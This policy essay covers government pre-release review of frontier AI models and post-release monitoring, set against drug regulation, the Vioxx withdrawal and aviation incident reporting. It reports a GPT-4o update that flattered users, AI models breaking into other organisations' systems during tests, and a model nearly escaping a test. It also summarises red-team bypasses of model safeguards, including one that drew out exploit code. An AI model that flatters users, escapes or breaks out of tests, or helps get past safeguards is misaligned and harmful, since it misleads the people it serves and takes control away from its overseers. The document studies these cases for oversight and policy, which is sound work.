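Governments could introduce approval gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers first notify the government of large training runs. As models become more dangerous, developers would have to submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need permission to start training. Drug law developed in a similar way. This approach would give officials time to learn which tests are useful, but a disaster could come before they have learned enough.

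A regulator could also approve a release in stages. *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers* (Yesil, 2026) discusses British recommendations to treat medical AI somewhat like a new driver, who has to practise under supervision before driving alone. A general-purpose model might go first to a thousand vetted users, then to business customers, and then to the public. If the vetted users made 300,000 requests without a serious accident, the rate of serious accidents for similar requests would probably be below 1 in 100,000.

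The first stage would reveal little about deliberate misuse, however, because vetting is supposed to keep attackers out. The developer would still need to red-team the model before opening it to everyone. It should publish the model's weights last, if at all.

Another possibility is to license the organisations that check models. Under a draft bill that members of Congress released in June 2026, a federal centre would license private organisations to audit whether frontier developers meet transparency rules. The centre would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Developers could then release models without waiting for government approval. But a transparency audit could confirm that a developer had described a dangerous model honestly without giving anyone the power to stop it.

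Approval could also cover only particular uses. A regulator might approve a model for summarising medical reports, after testing it on such reports, and require a new application before anyone used it to recommend treatment. This approach is much closer to drug approval, but it would not stop someone asking the same model for help with a virus. The developer would therefore need a separate assessment of dangerous abilities before offering the model for any use.

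## What happened when governments began testing frontier models?

Britain and the United States began testing frontier models before the debate over requiring approval was settled. Each announced a testing body in November 2023. Neither body could stop a release, but in June 2026 the American government used export controls to force a company to withdraw two models.

### The British and American testers

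Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. Both had "Safety" in their names until 2025, and both now concentrate on threats to national security. Their staff test whether a model could help people break into computers or make biological and chemical weapons. They also test how well a model's safeguards work by trying to get around them.

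Developers take part voluntarily. Under agreements with NIST, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

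The testers still published some results, including a joint report in November 2024 on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been on sale for about a month. The American team found that publicly known tricks usually got past the model's built-in safeguards. The finding was useful to anyone building a product on the model, but it had no legal consequence.

### From a restricted model to an executive order

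In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. They used it to find and repair flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged from public evidence that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

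No law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the next developer to build a similar one might release it. In May the government reached new testing agreements with AI companies. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the vetting he had in mind to vetting "an FDA drug". The agreements were much weaker than that, because CAISI could test only what companies chose to share.

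The White House was also drafting an executive order, but withdrew one version on 21 May after the president reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones (Arnold & Porter, 2026). That version would reportedly have asked developers to share models up to 90 days in advance.

President Trump signed a milder version on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, known as Executive Order 14409. Several agencies had 60 days to set up a review with three steps:

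1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
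3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners could then use the model to strengthen the defences of banks, power grids and other critical services.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as ending with public release. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not cross the threshold.

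Developers can decline to share their models, but they can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The order also bars using this part of it to create a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department took two models off the market.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations. Before the launch, the company worked with the American government, AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

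On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations explained on ChinaTalk that the department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that applies export rules to one company's product. Under those rules, giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

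The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later attributed it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If these results are right, attackers could already get everything the bypass gave them elsewhere.

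Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has published no evidence to check it against. But Anthropic was right to ask how much more an attacker could do with the bypass than with the tools already available, because an official deciding whether to withdraw a product needs to know that. Every leading model has some bypass, so finding another is weak evidence of danger.

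To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The public learned the government testers' opinion from the company they had tested, and can't check that account against a report from CAISI. Two days before the withdrawal, Mahasenan (2026) wrote in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models.

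The US government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June. Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

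The episode exposed a gap in measurement. Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

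Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is correct. It might score higher on the third, because as Anthropic understood it, the bypass was essentially a request for the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A shared scale would at least help officials and developers see where they disagreed, though the companies drafting it would benefit from making it lenient.

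### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited access on 26 June to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" but considered it the best way to get wider access approved. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" on 8 July. OpenAI fully launched the model the next day.

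Nobody outside the process knows what the officials tested in those two weeks, what they found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The delay may have prevented serious attacks or achieved nothing.

The agencies finished the framework for future reviews by their 1 August deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. On 4 August, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it. A month later, the companies were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

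Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During a review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release.

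Testing a nearly finished model lets the government examine almost the same system that customers will use. But it leaves little time to fix a serious fault, and it comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

The framework leaves out open models altogether. This is hard to defend on security grounds, since nobody can recall them after release.

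The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 2 September to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It later narrowed its request to a few kinds of document, including the framework, the legal authority for it, and records identifying the trusted partners. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. It did so despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

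One of the withheld records is "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a seven-page document dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government cited three exemptions from the freedom of information law, which protect classified material, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations or legal advice.

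Those grounds are hard to reconcile with what officials did in August, when they called the framework complete and showed it to companies. Both actions make it look less like an internal deliberation. When reporters asked why it was secret, a White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government may have classified parts of it, but has not said so publicly. The framework was still unpublished in early November.

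### What developers can find out

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She proposes judging this review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| Question | What was public by November 2026 | De Mooy's proposal |
|---|---|---|
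| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified hacking threshold; leaks describe a vague definition | Publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no stated rule for what happens afterwards | Allow release when time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific law |
| Who gets early access? | Roughly 100 organisations, chosen by unpublished criteria | Publish the criteria |
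| How can a developer challenge a decision? | The order creates no rights that a court can enforce | Give written reasons and a right of appeal to a different authority |
| What will the public learn? | The order requires no public report on the reviews | Publish yearly statistics, and announce restrictions promptly with reasons |

The first question matters a great deal to a company planning a model. Training can take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer needs to know in advance whether to plan for a review. A person familiar with the framework told Axios that the government's definition amounted to telling companies that they know when they are making a frontier model. That may be enough for OpenAI, which talks to officials constantly, but it is much less useful to a small company that was not at the meeting.

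Early access is also a competitive advantage. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals can find its own weaknesses first, and may learn to use the model for other work. Nolan (2026) reports that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets this head start.

### The case for secrecy

Much of the benchmark probably needs to be secret. A realistic test of hacking might include working attacks or flaws in software that people still use. Foreign intelligence services could also learn from it which attacks worry the NSA most. Secrecy also makes contamination and tuning harder.

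These are reasons to hide the tasks and perhaps the pass mark, but not a time limit or a right of appeal. Export controls have long combined secret assessments with public rules. De Mooy gives the example of encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered controls but kept its assessment methods classified. An AI rule could similarly require a review of any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, while the practice networks stay secret.

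Another possibility is that the government has few testing methods to hide. A Semafor columnist contrasts the framework with the public tests for drugs and cars, but suspects that the government has hardly developed its methods yet. The framework's length is consistent with this, since seven pages leave little room for a detailed procedure. But the benchmark is a separate classified project, so the methods may be better developed than the framework suggests.

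Secrecy also makes the tests hard to improve. Only people with a security clearance can look for faults in the NSA's benchmark, and perhaps few of the specialists who build such tests have one.

### Is this a licensing system?

The order could not have created a compulsory licence, because that would require a new law or authority from an existing one, which the order does not cite, according to Just Security. But the Commerce Department already had power over exports, and on 12 June it showed how much it could do with it. When officials asked OpenAI two weeks later to limit a release, the company's managers had just seen their main competitor lose its best product overnight.

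Critics with very different politics therefore see a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it that on the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the same argument at greater length and returned to it in October. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by the legal outlet Lawfare, Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that let it test Fable's safeguards.

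The Cato Institute calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open one. Cato opposes approving AI as the FDA approves drugs, but notes that the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds, under a law that Congress can oversee. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate privately over an accusation based on another company's report. Cato concludes that companies that refuse these tests will probably face retaliation.

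Anthropic's case does not quite support that last point, because the company had not refused. It had let the government test its safeguards before launch and still lost both models three days later. The case shows that cooperation gives a developer no protection. A drug company that wins approval knows what it may sell and on what terms, but a developer that completes a 30-day review gets no binding decision, and the Commerce Department can still act the day after release.

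Retaliation is also hard to rule out because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to label the company a supply chain risk. Conner accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without a written explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it was a sincere mistake, a punishment, or a sound decision based on secret intelligence.

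Two interventions in one month are also weak evidence about a permanent system. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, even though the model reached the company's own "Critical" level of hacking ability. Officials may have reviewed it thoroughly and been satisfied, or they may have had no objection to raise. The public doesn't know which, so it can't judge how strict the system is.

### Proposals for independent assessors and a new law

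The NSA director both sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes using research centres that already do classified government work, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

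These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they depend on money from the government rather than from AI developers. Several work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be more willing to correct a technical error than to tell an important client that its whole approach was wrong. The proposal would also leave the benchmark classified, so a developer might still not learn why its model had crossed the threshold.

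In June, before the Commerce Department sent its letter, an independent assessor could usefully have tried Amazon's prompts on a few models that were already on sale. Anthropic said on the day of the withdrawal that other public models could find the same flaws, so the check need not have taken long.

But the department used export law, not the executive order, to withdraw Fable, and it could do so again even if the NSA's benchmark were excellent and every trusted partner met published criteria. Conner therefore wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, and to require disclosure and court review whatever legal authority the government uses. Cato also wants Congress to set the rules and limit them to significant risks. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put a civilian agency in charge. Anthropic itself supports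 a legal power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

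## What do tests miss that only use reveals?

Even a careful review before release examines a model that hardly anyone has used. *Post-market monitoring*, the collection and study of evidence about a product after its release, can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT passed its tests and then began flattering users.

### The GPT-4o update

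OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o to improve ChatGPT's personality, but the new version agreed with people too readily, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. It also encouraged users' doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the update.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards a model's answers according to several signals, such as whether they are correct and safe. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had limited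 flattery.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests. In an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk.

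OpenAI therefore chose to trust good test results over a vague unease. But the A/B test could not settle the question, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The new training signal had the same weakness as the test that should have caught its effects.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

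OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behaviour problems, even if it could not measure them well and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes are sensible, but they mainly protect against a fault OpenAI now knows about. The company also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, so its tests had not kept up with how people used the product.

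### Vioxx

Merck sold its painkiller Vioxx for more than five years before withdrawing it. Vioxx was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers such as naproxen, which can cause ulcers and bleeding. The FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, which showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). David Graham, a safety scientist at the agency, disagreed, testifying to the Senate that a Merck study before approval had found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack at a low dose (Graham, 2004).

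Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to check the effect on the stomach. It compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and those on Vioxx had roughly half as much serious damage to the digestive system, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. If the two groups were the same size, that is about 20 people on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen.

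VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin can. The VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen was protective. But to explain the whole difference in heart attacks between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five, far more than aspirin does.

The FDA received these results in June 2000 and added them to the drug's label in April 2002. Graham testified that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

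The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether Vioxx could stop growths from returning in the bowel. It began in 2000, enrolled 2,600 patients and planned to treat them for three years, according to the Malta Medicines Authority. For the first 18 months, the Vioxx and placebo groups had similar numbers of heart attacks and strokes, and then the Vioxx group began to have more. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, without an order from the FDA.

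Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. Graham estimated that it caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30% to 40% of the people affected died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior at the FDA disputed the estimates at the same hearing. Grassley (2004), the senator who chaired it, said that 20 million Americans had reportedly taken the drug. On that figure, Graham's range works out to one extra case for every 140 to 230 users.

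OpenAI could act faster than Merck partly because users could see the flattery. A patient who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx had no way to tell whether the drug had caused it. An AI model could also cause harm that is this hard to trace.

### Rare, delayed and widespread harms

Some harms are too rare for a trial to detect. A drug that destroys the liver of one patient in 50,000 would probably harm nobody in a trial of 5,000 people, but it would harm about 400 people if 20 million took it.

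Other harms take longer to appear than the test lasts. Vioxx would have looked safe if the APPROVe trial had ended after a year. Williams and Scurrell argue that some of the harms they expect from AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill, also build up over months. A test that grades individual answers can't detect these harms, because each answer may look harmless.

The hardest harm to notice is a small increase in a problem that is already common. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 older people have a heart attack each year and a drug raises this to 15. In a six-week trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo, we would expect about two heart attacks in the drug group and one in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a million older people take the drug for a year, it causes 5,000 extra heart attacks. Doctors could easily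 overlook them among the 10,000 that would have happened anyway.

A chatbot could similarly make people slightly more likely to quit their jobs or stop taking their medicine. Many people do these things anyway, so even thousands of extra cases might not attract attention.

### Reports and medical records

Doctors and patients can tell the FDA about suspected side effects, and drug companies must pass on the reports they receive. Doctors report mainly out of professional duty, and reporting takes time they may not have. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. Voluntary reports still help with rare and striking harms. Doctors will worry about a few unexplained liver failures in healthy young adults, but they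 usually won't find heart attacks in people in their seventies suspicious.

Researchers can find common harms by searching medical records, even when nobody suspects the drug. Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied about 3,200 British Vioxx users who had had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared the three months before each event with earlier three-month periods for the same patient. Patients had been taking Vioxx in 42% of the periods just before an event and in 29% of the earlier ones. Because the method compares patients with themselves, lasting differences between people, such as sex or genes, can't explain the result.

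The researchers found that this method could have detected the danger within two years of the drug's launch. A more conventional comparison between patients needed three years and found a smaller risk. In both analyses, the researchers already knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator that searched for every harm from every drug would get many false alarms.

Even the faster method would have detected the risk later than VIGOR did. It would have been useful mainly for testing the theory about naproxen, because it did not compare Vioxx with naproxen. The FDA had a warning in 2000 but lacked evidence strong enough to overcome that reassuring explanation.

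Population figures are weaker evidence. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while Vioxx was on sale and closely tracked prescriptions for Vioxx and a similar drug. But in 2000 cardiologists adopted a broader definition of a heart attack, which would have raised the count even if the drugs had no effect.

Carpenter and Ezell note that an American government advisory committee has proposed a system like the FDA's for reporting harm from AI. Researchers already collect public reports of AI incidents. Williams and Scurrell cite Stanford University's AI Index, which lists 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Many more people were using AI in 2025, so the rise does not show that each use became more dangerous.

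An AI developer's closest equivalent to medical records is its store of past conversations. The developer could use them to compare the same users before and after an update, much as Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared patients with themselves. But a conversation rarely shows what the user did afterward, and outside researchers usually can't read these conversations.

### Confidential reports and accident investigations

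In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew who crashed.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have been able to report to NASA instead, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing what it has learned. Pilots also have a selfish reason to do so, because reporting an accidental violation within ten days usually lets them avoid an FAA penalty, although this does not cover crimes or accidents.

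After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board cannot fine anyone, and lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less to fear from helping it. The FAA must answer the board's recommendations but can reject them.

Confidential reporting can't help if people don't recognise what they need to report. A 737 MAX nearly crashed the day before its fatal flight, but the captain's maintenance report didn't mention the switches that had saved the aircraft.

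An equivalent for AI would let an engineer tell a body that could warn other developers, without naming the company, that a safeguard had been off for a week or that a model had nearly escaped from a test. California protects some employees of AI companies from retaliation when they report serious dangers, but this gives the companies no reason to volunteer their own near misses. AI also lacks an established accident investigator. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, an independent body could have examined both cases and looked for a shared cause.

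### Paying people to find flaws

Companies often repeat penetration tests because both the software and attackers' methods change. The testers' contract gives them permission as well as pay. An uninvited researcher who finds a flaw has neither, and could publish it or sell it to criminals. A bug bounty gives the researcher more reason to report the flaw to the software's maker.

Under *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to release a fix. The deadline gives the maker time to protect its customers and a reason not to ignore the report. Finders also want credit and assurance that the maker won't sue them. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar legal protection, called a *safe harbour*, for people who study AI safety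 in good faith.

Several AI developers already pay for reports of ways around their safeguards, but these flaws are harder to repair than most software bugs. A programmer can often remove a bug completely, but a new filter may block one version of a harmful request and miss another. The same trick may also work on several companies' models, so the finder has to warn all of them. Amanda Craig Deckard of Microsoft notes that the norm in software is to report a flaw to the company that can fix it. When a chatbot runs on another company's model, it may be unclear which of the two companies can fix the flaw.

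A bounty also works best when the finder can demonstrate the flaw on the spot. A researcher can show in a minute that a model gives dangerous instructions, but developers will need long studies to find harms like users becoming dependent on the model. Experience with pharmaceuticals suggests that developers may not finish those studies.

### Unfinished studies

When the FDA approves a drug, it often requires or requests further studies. In *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, Moore and Furberg (2014) found that by January 2013 companies had not fulfilled 50 of their 85 study commitments for drugs approved in 2008. Across all drugs, MM+M (2008) reported that companies had not started 911 of the studies they had promised, or 71% of those pending. Congress had just given the FDA more power to order such studies.

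Companies still fail to complete many required studies on time. By September 2024, 489 of the 1,636 required studies still open (30%) had fallen behind schedule or ended early, according to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. Of the 316 studies the agency had required in the 2018 financial year, companies had fulfilled 112 (35%) and were late with 75 (24%). The FDA had released them from another 64, for example because a study was no longer feasible, and the rest were on schedule. The agency also never received 13% of the progress reports due that year.

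Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, reports a more favourable analysis, published in July 2026 by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues. Of the 88 trials they found that the FDA had assigned when it approved drugs between 2016 and 2023, companies had completed 76 (86%) by the end of 2023. The FDA's figures aren't directly comparable, because the agency counted more than 2,000 requirements over seven years, including animal studies and requirements it imposed after approval, and it counts a requirement as fulfilled only once it has accepted the final report. Even in Siebert and colleagues' analysis, companies published the results of 94% of the completed efficacy trials but only 75% of the safety trials.

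A company has much less to gain from studying a drug once it is on sale, because the drug is already approved and a new study may reveal problems. AI companies face the same incentive, and their record so far is little better. Williams and Scurrell cite findings that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release, and that fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they used.

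### Laws on reporting AI incidents

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury after theft of or tampering with a model, or after loss of control of it; a catastrophe; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely | Critical safety incidents, in a law modelled on California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
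| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days under the voluntary code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Its law would not have required OpenAI to report the flattering update. The European Union's law would have required a report only if the update had led to one of the listed harms, such as serious damage to somebody's health. Williams and Scurrell expect high thresholds like these to make incident counts far too low.

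Near misses mostly fall outside the rules as well. If a model escapes from a test and breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone, California's provision on loss of control does not apply, though the one on deception might. Lawyers disagree about whether the European reporting duty covers accidents that happen before a model is released. A developer can be fined for hiding an incident that qualifies, but gains nothing by reporting a near miss. Pilots' reports to NASA are useful largely because they include near misses.

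There is no official public count yet of the reports developers have filed. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its first yearly summary is due from January 2027, when New York's duty begins.

### Tracing harm to a model

A developer can report an incident only if somebody connects the harm to its model. British medical records showed which patients had taken Vioxx and when, but no comparable record shows which version of which chatbot a person used before making a bad decision. The person may also have been ill, lonely or under pressure from others. In lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers who had grown attached to AI companions, the families and the companies can both cite real evidence from the teenagers' lives.

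Developers could learn more by delaying an update for a randomly chosen group of users. Suppose the old version leads to serious harm for 1 in 10,000 users a month, and the new one for 1.2 in 10,000. With 5 million people in each group, we would expect about 500 cases a month with the old version and 600 with the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. With 50,000 people in each group, we would expect 5 and 6 cases, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

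But the developer would need to find out who had been harmed, perhaps by searching conversations for signs of a crisis or asking users to share medical records. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and many would object to a company or government reading this to look for side effects. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring every request raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring the training of a model. Approved researchers could work with anonymised data, as they do with British medical records, but removing a name from a long personal conversation may not be enough to hide the person's identity.

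Open-weight models avoid this loss of privacy because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor their use. But this also prevents the developer from counting failures or comparing users before and after an update. Pharmacies stopped supplying Vioxx when Merck withdrew it, and OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning and a repaired version, but people can keep using the old one, and those who downloaded it for its dangerous abilities have a strong reason to do so.
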